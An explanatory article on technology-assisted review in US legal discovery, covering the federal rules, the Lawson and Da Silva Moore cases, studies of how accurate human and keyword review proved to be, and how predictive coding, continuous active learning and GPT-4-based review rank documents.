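# Technology-assisted review: how courts accepted machine reading in legal discovery

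## Discovery, document volume and the duty to search

Technology-assisted review (TAR) uses software to classify or rank the documents in a lawsuit, based on lawyers' decisions or instructions. Lawyers use it in discovery, the stage when each side must hand over relevant documents that the other has requested. Since 2012, courts in the United States have let lawyers use this software to decide which documents no lawyer will read, provided the process is reasonable. The usual evidence that the process worked is a random sample of the documents. This practice makes sense only in light of what the law already required of lawyers and the growing number of documents they faced.

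Discovery comes before trial. *Where the Money Goes*, a 2012 study of litigation costs by the nonprofit research institution RAND, gives its purposes as narrowing the issues, preventing surprise at trial and achieving substantial justice. The side that wants documents (the requesting party) describes them in writing, and its opponent (the responding party) searches its own records, decides what matches and hands that over. The responding party therefore has to find the emails that would hurt its own case, and the requesting party ordinarily sees only what it is given.

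A document is responsive if it falls within what the requesting party asked for, even if it isn't useful. Angel Mitchell (2020), a magistrate judge (a judicial officer who often manages pretrial matters in federal court), dealt with this difference in *Lawson v. Spirit Aerosystems, Inc.*, a Kansas contract case. Lawson, the former chief executive of the aircraft-parts maker Spirit, sued over retirement pay that the company had stopped. His requests were so broad that Spirit called many of the matching documents "technically responsive" but largely irrelevant to the dispute.

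A party may withhold responsive documents that are privileged, chiefly confidential communications between client and lawyer about legal advice. It must still claim the privilege openly and describe what it is withholding, usually in a list called a privilege log. In a later order in the same case, *Lawson v. Spirit AeroSystems, Inc.* (2020), the U.S. District Court for the District of Kansas counted 1,077 entries on Spirit's log for a single search. A party that produces a privileged document by mistake can demand it back, but the other side may already have read it. Responding parties therefore have their own reason to review documents before producing them.

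### What the federal rules require

The Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, which took effect in 1938, govern civil cases in the federal trial courts. U.S. Courts' *Federal Rules of Civil Procedure* quotes their purpose from Rule 1: "the just, speedy, and inexpensive determination of every action and proceeding." That purpose applies to all of discovery, which has to be inexpensive as well as just.

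*Title V. Disclosures and Discovery (Rules 26-37)* contains the detailed provisions. Under Rule 34, a party may request documents in the other side's "possession, custody, or control", and it must describe each item or category with "reasonable particularity". The responding party normally has 30 days to answer in writing. If it objects, it must state whether it is withholding responsive material on that basis. Rule 34 does not prescribe a search method, so a company may read every file it has, ask its employees where the important papers are, or run keyword searches.

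Rule 26(b)(1) limits discovery to material that is not privileged, bears on a claim or defense, and is "proportional to the needs of the case". To assess proportionality, judges weigh the importance of the issues, the amount of money in dispute, each side's access to the information, the parties' resources, how far the documents would help to resolve the issues, and whether the burden outweighs the likely benefit. Ahmadia, Reff and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in Document Review*, trace proportionality to a 1983 amendment that let courts limit unduly burdensome discovery. In 2015 the rulemakers moved the test into the definition of what is discoverable.

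*Lawson* illustrates this weighing. Between $39 million and $53 million was at stake, and the disputed search would cost about $600,000. Mitchell did not find that ratio unreasonable in itself. But Spirit had already produced some 40,000 pages by interviewing employees and pulling targeted files, and the extra search Lawson insisted on added little. The responding party usually pays for its own search, but Mitchell made Lawson pay for this one. The district judge, Melgren (2020), affirmed the order that November in *Lawson v. Spirit Aerosystems, Inc.*

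Rule 26(g) requires at least one lawyer of record to sign every discovery response, or the party personally if it has no lawyer. The signature certifies that, to the best of the signer's knowledge "formed after a reasonable inquiry", the response is consistent with the rules, has no improper purpose such as delay, and is neither unreasonable nor unduly burdensome. If the certification violates the rule without substantial justification, the court must sanction the signer, the client or both.

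The same rule uses stronger words, "complete and correct", but only for the initial disclosures, in which each side must identify the witnesses and documents it may use for its own case. A lawyer who signs a response to a document request certifies that they made a reasonable inquiry, not that the response is complete. Magistrate Judge Andrew Peck relied on that difference in *Da Silva Moore v. Publicis Groupe* (2012), which appears to be the first decision to approve TAR. A reasonable inquiry can miss documents, and the rule does not require it to be done by reading.

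### Reading everything, and searching by keyword

For a long time, the search consisted mostly of reading. In linear review, people open documents one after another and code each one, meaning they mark it as responsive or not and privileged or not. Senior lawyers did little of this. Peck describes manual review as a job for "the most junior staff", and as collections grew, the work moved further away from senior lawyers. RAND found companies turning to temporary lawyers, outsourcing firms with pools of contract lawyers, and English-speaking lawyers in India and the Philippines, although worries about security, supervision and privilege limited the use of lawyers abroad.

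The billing records in *Lawson* show the work close up. Seventeen contract lawyers in Nashville did the first-level review, most of them at $55 an hour. They coded for responsiveness, for privilege and for two grades of confidentiality, in files that included long presentations and spreadsheets with many sheets. Lawyers from Spirit's two law firms then checked what the first team had marked responsive. The U.S. District Court for the District of Kansas worked out the first team's pace at about 26 documents an hour, against a common range of 30 to 100, and accepted it as reasonable for material of that kind. (Software had already ranked these documents, so the team did not have to read all of them. For the ones it did read, the work was the same as in any linear review.)

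The other old method is the keyword search. The parties agree on a list of custodians, the people whose files will be searched, and a list of words, often joined by connectors such as AND and OR. Reviewers then read only the documents that contain the words. This is a form of culling, the removal of documents before the main review begins, and it can greatly shrink a collection. But somebody has to guess the words, and the search misses documents that discuss the subject in other words. Peck compares the usual practice to the children's game Go Fish, because the requesting party proposes words without knowing what is in the other side's documents, and the responding party's own lawyers often do not know either.

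Search terms also return many irrelevant documents. The *Da Silva Moore* plaintiffs were women alleging discrimination in pay and promotion at MSL, a public relations firm. The word "training" alone had 165,208 hits in the firm's records, and "compensation" had 55,602. In *Lawson*, one proposed term covered spellings of "Elliott", the name of an investment firm in the background of the case, but Spirit had more than 60 current or former employees with that name. Another proposed term was "fuselage", though Spirit builds fuselages.

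Mitchell spent months trying to improve the keyword searches. Lawson's first full list had 803 terms, counting alternatives separately, and returned 304,272 documents from ten custodians. Spirit read a sample of 384 and found 7.8% responsive. Mitchell then limited Lawson to 25 terms, which Lawson was to tailor to each custodian. The new searches returned about 322,000 documents, and the samples averaged 5.1% responsive, against a target of 85%.

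### Volume and cost

Huge document collections are older than email. Ahmadia and colleagues quote a judge who marveled, in a 1972 dissent in an IBM antitrust case, at 17 million pages weighing 87 tons. IBM was one of the largest companies in the world, but much smaller disputes now involve millions of documents too. In *Lawson*, one man's dispute over his retirement agreement, the files of ten custodians held 1.8 million documents, or 1.2 million after Spirit removed duplicates. The largest collections have also kept growing. Ahmadia and colleagues cite 80 million pages in a 2011 antitrust case and more than nine terabytes of data in a 2022 product-liability case.

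In *Da Silva Moore*, MSL had about three million electronic documents from the agreed custodians. It proposed to review and produce only the 40,000 that its software ranked highest, at an estimated cost of $5 a document, or $200,000 in total. At the same rate, the whole collection would have cost $15 million. At the pace of the *Lawson* reviewers, three million documents would take about 115,000 hours, or more than 57 years of full-time work for one person. At 100 documents an hour, they would still take 15 years.

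RAND doubted that reviewers could work faster or cost less. At a hundred documents an hour, a reviewer has 36 seconds for each. A trained speed reader takes in about 1,000 words a minute with half the comprehension, so 36 seconds is enough for 600 words, or a page and a half, with no time left to think or click. Vendors who group near-identical documents or sort emails into conversations claim rates of up to 500 documents an hour, which is plausible only if reviewers make one decision for dozens of similar documents at once. RAND also thought that the pay of American contract lawyers might already be as low as it would go.

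This mattered because most of the money went to review. In the cases RAND studied, review accounted for about 73% of the cost of producing electronic documents, processing for 19%, and collection for 8%. These figures, from 2012, are median shares from 57 cases at eight very large companies. The companies chose the cases, so RAND warns against generalizing from them. In 2026, Ahmadia and colleagues still described public information on the cost of lawyers' review as limited, and *Lawson* was one of the few cases they could cite.

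They cite it as a case in which Spirit produced about 24,000 documents from a set of 322,524, at an end-to-end cost of $791,700.21. According to the court's orders, Spirit requested that sum, but the U.S. District Court for the District of Kansas awarded $754,029.46. The requested sum includes fees for arguing over the search in court and excludes roughly $139,000 that Spirit had already spent on testing keywords. Spirit produced or withheld as privileged 23,951 documents, but only 9,128 of those it produced were responsive. The rest were "family members", such as the attachments to a responsive email. On Spirit's figure, the cost was about $87 for each responsive document. When Lawson later asked for judgment without a trial, only one of his 95 exhibits came from the search.

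Because the software put the documents most likely to be relevant first, the contract lawyers read only 76,802 of the 322,524, and their first-level review cost about $172,000. At the same cost per document, reading the whole set would have cost about $724,000 before any second check. Keyword searches had already narrowed the set from 1.2 million documents.

### Measuring what a search found

Arguments about whether a search was good enough use a few ratios. Suppose a collection holds 1,000 documents, 100 of them responsive. A review marks 120 documents as responsive, 80 of them correctly.

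| | Responsive | Not responsive | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marked responsive | 80 | 40 | 120 |
| Set aside (the null set) | 20 | 860 | 880 |
| Total | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

Suppose a collection of 1,000 documents contains 100 responsive ones, and a review process marks 120 documents as responsive, 80 of them correctly. Prevalence, or richness, is the share of the collection that is responsive, here 10% (100 of 1,000). Recall is the share of all responsive documents that the process found, here 80% (80 of 100). Precision is the share of the documents marked responsive that really are, here 67% (80 of 120). Peck calls recall a measure of completeness and precision a measure of accuracy. The null set is everything the process set aside as non-responsive, here 880 documents. Elusion is the share of the null set that is actually responsive, here 2.3% (20 of 880).

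*Lawson* involved two 85% figures that are easy to confuse, one for precision and one for recall. Mitchell asked for search terms with an 85% responsiveness rate, meaning that 85% of the documents they returned should be responsive. High precision limits how many irrelevant documents the reviewing side has to read, but Mitchell told the parties that they might lose some responsive documents. The requesting party cares more about recall, the share of all responsive documents that are found. Spirit later stopped its software-assisted review at 85% recall, which left about 15% of the responsive documents in the set unfound or unproduced.

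A search can also have a low elusion rate and still miss a large share of the responsive documents. In the table, elusion is only 2.3%, but the 20 missed documents are a fifth of everything the requesting party was entitled to see. A low elusion rate is easier to get when prevalence is low. Only 3.3% of the *Lawson* set was responsive, so if Spirit had set aside every document without looking at one, elusion would have been 3.3% and recall zero.

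In a real case, nobody knows the column totals at the start. The responding party knows that it marked 120 documents and set aside 880, but it can learn about the 20 it missed only if people read the whole null set, or read a random sample of it and accept a margin of error. Either way, the figures depend on a human reader's decision about what counts as responsive, and two readers sometimes disagree.

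## How accurate human document review was found to be

From 1985 on, a handful of researchers measured how much searchers and reviewers actually find, and the results badly weakened the assumption that careful reading catches nearly everything. Lawyers had long treated such reading as the standard for judging every other way of finding documents. Under that assumption, any faster method was a compromise that a party had to justify.

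Rule 26(g) requires a reasonable inquiry. In *Document Categorization in Legal Electronic Discovery* (2010), Roitblat, Kershaw and Oot assumed that the common practice of having trained reviewers examine each document meets that requirement. They argued that a computer system that does the job equally well should then count as reasonable too. By this argument, the software only has to be as good as the reviewers, even if they are not very good.

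### What keyword searchers missed

The earliest of these studies, Blair and Maron's *An Evaluation of Retrieval Effectiveness for a Full-Text Document-Retrieval System* (1985), tested keyword searching rather than page-by-page reading. The searches covered just under 40,000 documents, about 350,000 pages, that lawyers were using to defend a large corporate lawsuit. Roitblat and colleagues say the lawsuit concerned a computerized San Francisco Bay Area train that failed to stop at the end of the line.

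Two defense lawyers wrote 51 requests for information. Paralegals who knew the case turned each request into queries for STAIRS, a full-text search system from IBM. The lawyers read and graded the results, and could ask for as many further searches as they liked. Work on a request ended only when the lawyer stated in writing that the searches had found more than 75% of the relevant documents.

Blair and Maron then looked for what the searches had missed. For most requests, fewer than 2% of the documents were relevant, so a useful random sample of the whole collection would have been unmanageably large. They sampled instead from the parts where they expected to find relevant documents, and the lawyers judged these samples in the belief that they were ordinary search results. Relevant documents elsewhere went uncounted, which makes the recall figures upper limits. Over the 40 requests that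 Blair and Maron scored, recall averaged 20% and ranged from 2.8% to 78.7%. (They used the other 11 to check their methods.)

Precision, the share of retrieved documents that were relevant, averaged 79%, which helps to explain the lawyers' confidence. They saw only the retrieved documents and could not tell from them what was missing.

The main problem was vocabulary. The lawyers searched for "accident", but people involved in it tended to write about an "unfortunate situation" or a "difficulty", and the minutes of one meeting opened with "We all know why we're here". Blair and Maron spent more than 40 hours tracing the names of a single device. The lawyers had searched for "trap correction". It appeared in other documents as the "wire warp" or the "shunt correction system", its inventor wrote of the "Roman circle method", and everyone who tested it in another city called it the "air truck".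 Blair and Maron stopped there because they had run out of time.

Large collections make this worse, because a single common word can return more than 10,000 documents and the searcher must add words to narrow the results. Suppose a searcher has a 60% chance of thinking of one useful word, which appears in 70% of the relevant documents, and a 50% chance of thinking of another, which appears in 60% of them. If these chances are independent, the probability that a query requiring both words finds a given relevant document is 0.6 × 0.7 × 0.5 × 0.6, or 12.6%. With five required words, and a 70% chance both of thinking of each word and of its appearing in a relevant document, the probability falls to 0.7 to the tenth power, or 2.8%. Queries with four or five required terms were not unusual in the test.

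Salton (1986), an information-retrieval researcher, disputed that keyword searching had to perform so poorly. As Grossman and Cormack (2011) report in *Technology-Assisted Review in E-Discovery Can Be More Effective and More Efficient*, Salton thought the searchers could have raised recall by broadening their queries or using the system's ranking feature, though this would have lowered precision. That is surely right in principle, but STAIRS could rank only sets of up to 200 documents. Blair and Maron had already compared the searcher to someone who buys a combination lock and then has to work out the combination.

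The 20% figure comes from one system and one case, with searchers who had reason to keep their results short. It is not evidence against human readers, because the lawyers' own reading set the standard of relevance. When Blair and Maron gave the lawyers some of the same documents again without telling them, the lawyers' judgments were almost perfectly consistent. Roitblat and colleagues point out that Blair and Maron even recommended having people read the documents and assign index terms to them.

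### How often reviewers agree

Roitblat and colleagues had records from a much more typical review team than two lawyers who had worked on a case from the start. When the telephone company Verizon was acquiring its competitor MCI, the U.S. Department of Justice demanded documents for an antitrust review. For Verizon, 225 attorneys worked 16 hours a day, seven days a week, for about four months. They coded 1.6 million documents at a cost of $13.6 million, or about $8.50 each.

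About two years later, two teams of five experienced reviewers each coded the same random sample of 5,000 documents from that collection, without knowing the original decisions. Two commercial software systems also classified the whole usable database, about 1.8 million documents. Roitblat and colleagues then compared all four results with the original review. Besides agreement, recall and precision, they reported F1, which combines recall (R) and precision (P) as 2PR/(P + R). F1 is closer to the lower of the two. For example, a recall of 40% and a precision of 60% give an F1 of 48%.

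| Compared with the original review | Agreement | Recall | Precision | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human team A | 75.6% | 48.8% | 19.7% | 28.0% |
| Human team B | 72.0% | 53.9% | 18.3% | 27.3% |
| Software system C | 83.2% | 45.8% | 27.1% | 34.1% |
| Software system D | 83.6% | 52.7% | 29.5% | 37.8% |

The two human teams agreed with each other on 70.3% of the documents. That figure overstates how well they did, because most documents in a collection like this are plainly irrelevant. The original attorneys had marked only 9.8% of the sample as responsive, so a reviewer who marked every document as not responsive would have agreed with them about 90% of the time.

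Agreement on the responsive documents was far lower. Grossman and Cormack calculated that both teams had marked only 28.1% of the 2,067 documents that at least one team marked as responsive. Each team's overlap with the original review was about 16%.

Other researchers got similar results. In a 2011 study, Barnett and Godjevac, consultants at the software company Autonomy, had seven teams code the same set of documents. Each pair of teams agreed on 66% to 85% of the documents, but all seven agreed on only 43%, and all seven marked only 9% "responsive". People outside law disagree too. Grossman and Cormack cite a study by Ellen Voorhees in which professional information analysts judged documents on 49 non-legal topics, and the overlap between any two analysts was 42% to 49%. Voorhees concluded that 65% recall at 65% precision was a practical upper limit for a search system, because people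 agree with each other no better than that.

Roitblat argued in *On Some Selected Search Secrets* (2012), a post on the blog of his company, OrcaTec, that this limit comes from the people who do the scoring. An excellent system will get a mediocre score if it is measured against erratic reviewers' decisions, and better reviewers would raise its score without any change to the software.

The Verizon study has exactly this weakness, and Roitblat and colleagues admitted that they could not say which documents were truly relevant. Oot, one of the three authors and a senior litigator at Verizon, had settled the 1,487 disagreements between the two human teams. Grossman and Cormack used his decisions, together with the decisions on which the teams had agreed, as an alternative answer key. Team A's F1 rose from 28% to 68%, and team B's from 27% to 67%. The teams' work was the same in both calculations.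 (The new key also flattered them, since it counted every decision they shared as correct.)

One of the software systems had drawn on Oot's decisions, so nobody could use the new key to score the software fairly. Grossman and Cormack called the comparison between people and software inconclusive, because the software's advantage was small next to the effect of changing the key. Roitblat and colleagues had written that the systems were at least as accurate as a human re-review on every measure. Their own recall figures do not fully support this, since system C scored lower than both human teams. But a second human review reproduced the first no better than the software did, and that alone made it hard to treat the first as a gold standard.

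### Assisted and manual review on the same requests

A better test would score people and software on the same requests against a more careful answer key. Grossman, a lawyer, and Cormack, a computer scientist at the University of Waterloo, found material for such a test in the Legal Track of the Text Retrieval Conference (TREC), a series of research exercises that the U.S. National Institute of Standards and Technology hosts. Both later helped coordinate the track.

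In 2009, the TREC Legal Track organizers used 836,165 emails and attachments from Enron, the energy company, captured around the time of its collapse. They wrote a mock complaint and seven mock document requests. Eleven teams took part, each with its own mixture of software and human work. A senior lawyer called the Topic Authority defined what was responsive to each request. The organizers modeled this role on the lawyer who must certify a production to the court, and who may consider legal strategy and tactics when deciding which documents are responsive.

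To score the teams, reviewers coded a sample of about 7,000 documents for each request. On some requests the reviewers were mostly law students, and on others they were lawyers from professional review companies. The teams could appeal any decision to the Topic Authority, whose ruling was final. Decisions that nobody appealed counted as correct.

Grossman and Cormack realized that they could treat the reviewers' first decisions as a manual review and score them against the final answers. They compared these with the five submissions of two strong teams. H5, a San Francisco search firm, handled the request about document destruction, and Cormack's own team at Waterloo handled the other four. Each pair in the table lists the assisted result first and the manual result second.

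| Request | Manual reviewers | Recall | Precision | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Prepay" commodity transactions | Law students | 77.8% / 75.6% | 91.2% / 5.0% | 84.0% / 9.5% |
| Transactions under an accounting standard | Law students | 67.3% / 79.9% | 88.4% / 26.7% | 76.4% / 40.0% |
| Financial forecasts | Professionals | 86.5% / 25.2% | 69.2% / 12.5% | 76.9% / 16.7% |
| Document destruction | Professionals | 76.2% / 36.9% | 84.4% / 25.5% | 80.1% / 30.2% |
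| Football and gambling | Professionals | 76.1% / 79.0% | 90.7% / 89.0% | 82.8% / 83.7% |
| Average | | 76.7% / 59.3% | 84.7% / 31.7% | 80.0% / 36.0% |

The assisted reviews had much higher precision on four of the five requests, and the average differences in precision and F1 were far too large to be due to chance. The evidence for better recall is weaker. The assisted reviews found far more of the responsive documents on two requests, but the differences on the other three were not statistically significant, and neither was the difference in average recall. The claim that assisted review was better overall therefore rests mainly on precision. A requesting party, who mostly cares about recall, could conclude that these assisted reviews were no worse than manual ones and sometimes much better.

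The assisted teams also read much less than an exhaustive review would require. On average, they examined 15,521 documents for each request, or 1.9% of the collection, with a range of 0.5% to 4.1%. People on the Waterloo team looked at every document they submitted. They began with ordinary searches and judged about 12,500 documents, at 22 seconds each. They trained their software on those decisions, had it rank the rest, and reviewed about 50,000 more from the top of the ranking down, at about three seconds each. Waterloo's four requests took about 118 hours in all.

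By contrast, H5's staff sampled and read 20,000 documents and wrote many very narrow queries, each of which might catch only a few documents. The company declined to say how many hours this took, so the 1.9% measures only documents read, not total labor.

The article reached the courts quickly. Grossman and Cormack, in *Selected Court Citations*, list *Da Silva Moore* among the opinions that cite it.

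### Mistakes or differences of opinion

Low recall might matter less if the missed documents were borderline, so Grossman and Cormack examined 211 documents that the professional reviewers had rejected but that both the assisted team and the Topic Authority considered responsive. They judged 65% to be responsive on any reasonable reading, 31% to be responsive only under the Topic Authority's written guidelines, and 4% to be open to debate. The first group included an email in which an Enron employee wrote "I'll be shredding 'till 11am", which a reviewer had coded as not responsive to the request about document destruction.

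Grossman and Cormack returned to the question in *Inconsistent Responsiveness Determination in Document Review* (2012), which opened with a game. Eleven people, most of them well-known lawyers and judges in the field, had to judge without a ruler which of 25 printed letter T's were taller than they were wide. Their accuracy ranged from 48% to 96%, and some pairs agreed on fewer than one T in five, even though a ruler would have settled every case. Grossman and Cormack argued that disagreement among reviewers likewise does not show that responsiveness is a matter of opinion.

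For the main experiment, they examined samples of the decisions that the Topic Authorities had overturned, across all seven requests. They agreed with the Topic Authority nearly 90% of the time, thought the Topic Authority clearly wrong about 5% of the time, and found about 5% of the documents arguable. They had expected most of the documents to be borderline.

Grossman and Cormack acknowledged that they were not neutral judges. Grossman had been the Topic Authority, the person with the final word, for the document-destruction request. She later reviewed ten of her rulings that Cormack had questioned, without seeing how anyone had coded the documents before. She confirmed five, reversed three and called two arguable. These documents were unusually hard, so the results are weak evidence of her general error rate, but they do show that a Topic Authority can change her mind.

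The researchers Webber, Chandar and Carterette suggested that judgments of relevance are inherently fuzzy, a view that e-Discovery Team's *Analysis of the Official Report on the 2011 TREC Legal Track* (2012) contrasts with Grossman and Cormack's.

Both views can be partly right, because a reviewer can only be wrong relative to someone's definition of relevance. The Topic Authority for document destruction counted automatic warnings about nearly full mailboxes as relevant, since they told employees to delete messages. A reviewer could easily disagree, but once the guidelines settled the point, Grossman and Cormack could treat rejecting such a warning as a clear error. Their low figure for arguable documents therefore depends on having detailed guidelines written by one person.

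Lawyers also have reasons to define responsiveness differently. Roitblat and colleagues quote Topic Authorities from the 2008 exercise, who said that lawyers draw the line in different places for different opponents, and even at different times in the same case. In the Verizon study, the re-reviewers marked 24% and 29% of the sample as responsive, compared with 9.8% in the original review. At least some of that gap probably arose because the re-reviewers read the government's request more broadly, since carelessness alone would hardly produce such a large difference.

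### Whether the comparison was fair

The manual reviewers in the 2009 exercise read only a sample of the collection. Grossman and Cormack used it to estimate how the reviewers would have done on the whole collection, a method that can exaggerate the effect of a few mistakes. On the "prepay" request, the students marked 603 documents in the sample as responsive and the Topic Authority overturned 363 of those decisions, so about 40% stood. The estimated precision for the whole collection was 5%. The organizers had sampled most heavily where the teams' submissions conflicted, so a wrong mark in a thinly sampled part of the collection counted for many more documents in the estimate.

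Grossman and Cormack thought the sampling had, if anything, helped the manual reviewers. The sample contained a higher proportion of relevant documents than the collection did, and people reading hundreds of thousands of mostly irrelevant emails would get bored and miss more. The reviewers also had more detailed guidelines than the teams. These arguments are plausible, but nobody tested them by having people read all 836,165 documents.

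The appeals are a more serious problem. A manual reviewer's decisions were the answer key until a team appealed them, so each reviewer began with a perfect score that could only fall. In OrcaTec's post, Roitblat compared this to moving the target after the arrow had been shot. In the 2008 exercise, successful appeals raised one team's recall by 47%, to 62.4%. In 2009, the Topic Authorities upheld 89% of the appeals, which suggests that most of them corrected real mistakes. But teams had no reason to appeal when a reviewer had made the same mistake as their software, so those errors stayed in the answer key.

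William Webber, one of the researchers on the other side of the argument about fuzziness, went back to the 2009 data. He presented the work at a workshop in Beijing and said that Grossman and Cormack's article had inspired it (quoted in Durusau, 2011, *How accurate can manual review be?*). According to OrcaTec, Webber found that some individual reviewers had higher recall and precision than the best computer system on some tasks. If so, the manual averages may reflect which reviewers the organizers recruited more than any limit on how accurately people can review documents.

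Roitblat replied that the data could not support this. Each reviewer had coded only one batch of about 500 documents, and nobody else had checked the same batch. Some reviewers would have scored well by luck or because they drew easy documents, so it isn't fair to pick out the best of them afterward and compare them with software scored on everything. He added that the appeals had made the scores of people and software depend on each other, which made a simple statistical comparison invalid. That objection applies to Grossman and Cormack's comparison as much as to Webber's, so in Roitblat's view these studies were not evidence for or against predictive coding.

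That seems too strict. The shredding email is responsive by anyone's standard, and professional reviewers missed many documents like it. Roitblat also makes a more practical point that is hard to answer. Even if some reviewers can beat the software, the usual alternative to it is a large team of inexpensive contract lawyers or a keyword search.

The studies establish that exhaustive manual review is fallible, often badly so, and that some assisted processes can match or beat it, but they don't show that any particular product will. Grossman and Cormack wrote that not all technology-assisted reviews are "created equal". They chose their two teams out of eleven because they expected those teams to make the best case for assisted review, and they corrected their statistics for that selection.

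Results from other years show how much the processes vary. In the 2008 exercise, according to Roitblat and colleagues, the median recall was 21% and the median precision 27%. The human re-reviewers in the Verizon study had lower precision, at 18% and 20%, but more than twice the recall. Grossman, Cormack and Roegiest (2017), in *Automatic and Semi-Automatic Document Selection for Technology-Assisted Review*, report on a 2016 exercise that scored each process at the point where its recall and precision were equal. Two processes in which people helped to select the documents scored 0.67 and 0.51, while a fully automatic one scored 0.71.

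## How the software decides which documents matter

TAR products differ mainly in how lawyers convey what counts as responsive. In predictive coding, lawyers code a set of example documents as responsive or not, and the software scores the rest. In continuous active learning, lawyers keep coding the top-ranked documents, and the software updates the ranking based on their decisions. In generative AI review, they write instructions in ordinary language, and a large language model (the kind of program behind chatbots) applies them to each document. Lawyers have used software trained on coded examples since about 2005, according to *Beyond the Bar*, a 2024 study by Omrani, Yang and colleagues from Redgrave Data and the review-software maker Relativity.

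### Predictive coding

Predictive coding, or TAR 1.0, starts with an index. The software extracts the text of every document and records which words appear and how often, usually giving more weight to words that are rare in the collection. Each document becomes a long list of numbers. The simplest systems ignore word order, so two emails that use the same words the same number of times get the same list, even if they mean opposite things.

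Lawyers then code a seed set, the first batch of training documents. They typically draw part of it at random and add documents they already know to be important. A program called a classifier turns these decisions into a weight for each word. It compares its predictions with the lawyers' coding, adjusts the weights to reduce errors, and repeats this many times. Words that are common in responsive documents and rare elsewhere end up with positive weights.

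Suppose the other side has asked for documents about a company's decision to close its Dayton plant. After training, the classifier has a base value of −3 and weights for four words: "closure" (+2), "severance" (+1.5), "plant" (+1) and "lunch" (−1.5). The software adds the base value to the weights of the words in an email to get a sum, s, then converts s into a score between 0 and 100% with the logistic function, 1/(1 + e^−s).

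| Email | Sum | Score | Responsive? |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Draft severance terms for the plant closure" | −3 + 1.5 + 1 + 2 = 1.5 | 82% | Yes |
| "Road closure near the plant, leave early" | −3 + 2 + 1 = 0 | 50% | No |
| "The board wants Dayton dark by June" | −3 | 5% | Yes |
| "Lunch at the plant on Friday?" | −3 + 1 − 1.5 = −3.5 | 3% | No |

With a cutoff of 40%, reviewers read only the first two emails. The one about the road closure wastes a few seconds of a reviewer's time. Missing the email about the board is more serious, and it results from the same vocabulary problem Blair and Maron found in keyword searches. A real classifier is less prone to this error because it uses thousands of words and doesn't depend on any single one. Some products also group words that tend to occur together. But a simple classifier has no useful weight for a word that never appeared in the training documents.

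To test the training, experts on the case code a separate random sample, called the control set, that isn't used for training. They compare their decisions with the software's predictions for the same documents. If the match is poor, lawyers code more training documents and try again; MSL's plan in *Da Silva Moore* had seven such rounds. Once the results are acceptable, the team stops training the model, scores the whole collection and picks a cutoff. With a lower cutoff, reviewers find more responsive documents but have to read more irrelevant ones.

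The software is hard to train on rare subjects. If 1% of a collection is responsive, 1,000 random training documents will contain only about ten responsive ones, which may not cover all the ways people wrote about the subject. Ahmadia and colleagues point out that once a team has used the control set to decide whether to keep training, the set may no longer give an unbiased measure of the final result, so the team should draw a new sample.

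A fixed model can also become outdated as the collection grows. In large cases, new documents keep arriving for months or years, and they may concern people or events that the seed set did not cover. For this reason, Omrani and colleagues describe the coding of training documents as "an ongoing and distracting chore." It is also expensive, since senior lawyers often do it.

### Continuous active learning

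Continuous active learning, or TAR 2.0, has no separate training phase. Reviewers start by coding a few documents from a keyword search or a random sample. The software uses their coding to rank the collection and gives them the highest-ranked documents next. It updates the ranking as they code more documents, and they continue until few of the documents they open are responsive. The Waterloo team used a similar method in the 2009 TREC exercise.

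In the Dayton example, a reviewer near the top of the ranking might code several responsive emails that mention both "severance" and "Dayton". If "Dayton" then gets a weight of +2, the score of the email about the board rises from 5% to 27%. That is still below the old cutoff of 40%, but reviewers here work by rank, not by a fixed score. The email now ranks above all the lunch invitations, so a reviewer may reach it.

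The process produces a set of documents that people have read and marked responsive, and a remainder that nobody has read. In the usual version, people therefore make the final decision about what the other side receives, but the software determines which documents stay unread.

Cormack and Grossman tested this approach in a 2014 conference paper, *Evaluation of Machine-Learning Protocols for Technology-Assisted Review in Electronic Discovery*. They used eight review tasks, four from the 2009 TREC exercise and four from real legal matters. A program simulated the reviewer by supplying the existing coding decision for each document the software selected, so they could count how many documents a person would have had to read to reach any given level of recall.

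They compared three ways of choosing the training documents. In simple passive learning, the classifier had no part in the choice. In simple active learning, the simulated reviewer coded the documents about which the classifier was least certain. In continuous active learning, the reviewer coded the documents ranked most likely to be responsive. Both active methods began with a keyword search and needed significantly less reading than passive learning (p < 0.01). Continuous active learning generally did best, and it did not require deciding when training was complete. Even for passive learning, starting with keyword results worked better than starting with a random sample.

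These results went against the idea that training documents should be chosen at random to keep lawyers' assumptions from shaping the classifier. But Cormack and Grossman were evaluating a method they favored, and their simulated review didn't account for human reviewers getting tired or changing their minds partway through.

Real reviewers also make mistakes. Cameron points out in *Gen AI TAR* that when a reviewer wrongly rejects a responsive document, it drops out of the production and also becomes a training example of what is not responsive. Similar documents may then fall in the ranking.

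The ranking can also miss a whole subject if early decisions push it to the bottom and nobody looks there. Ahmadia and colleagues recommend sampling the low-ranked documents from time to time, and note that well-designed products mix some random documents into the reviewers' queue. Reviewers usually treat a falling yield of relevant documents as the signal to stop, but whether stopping is safe is a separate statistical question.

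The cost depends mainly on how many responsive documents there are, since people have to read nearly all of them. Cormack and Grossman (2026), in *Comparing GenAI to Machine Learning and Manual Review for eDiscovery*, use a variant called Scalable Continuous Active Learning (S-CAL), which avoids this by having people code a fixed number of documents, chosen as a weighted sample, while the software classifies the rest. S-CAL also estimates its own recall and precision at each possible cutoff. As in the Dayton example, though, a document may then be produced because the software classified it as responsive.

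### Generative AI review

In generative AI review, lawyers write out what makes a document responsive, much as they would in guidelines for contract lawyers. They describe the case, the people and companies involved, and the subjects of the requests. For each document, the software combines these criteria with the document's text into a prompt, the input to the language model.

Omrani and colleagues used OpenAI's GPT-4 in their prototype. They prompted the model to pick out passages that might make a document responsive, give reasons for and against, and only then score the document: 1 for not responsive, 2 for borderline, 3 for responsive and 4 for very responsive. They counted a score of 2 or more as responsive. They left the guidelines on legal privilege out of the prompt because instructions unrelated to responsiveness can make the results worse.

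Relativity's commercial product, aiR for Review, works similarly. According to ComplexDiscovery's *Federal magistrate judge treats LinkedIn's Relativity aiR workflow as TAR*, it returns for each document a recommendation, a rationale, and citations to the supporting passages. It needs no seed set because a language model is trained on enough text to connect "wants Dayton dark" with closing a plant, even if no lawyer has coded an example.

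Lawyers still have to test the criteria. Ahmadia and colleagues recommend starting with a small, varied set of documents, comparing the model's decisions with those of experts on the case, and rewriting whatever caused the disagreements. The team then tests the revised criteria on a random sample of about 1,000 documents that people have coded. If recall and precision are good enough, the team runs the model on the whole collection. The person writing the prompt should not see the test sample, because they could fit the wording to those documents. The team may need to test again if the prompt, the model or the collection changes.

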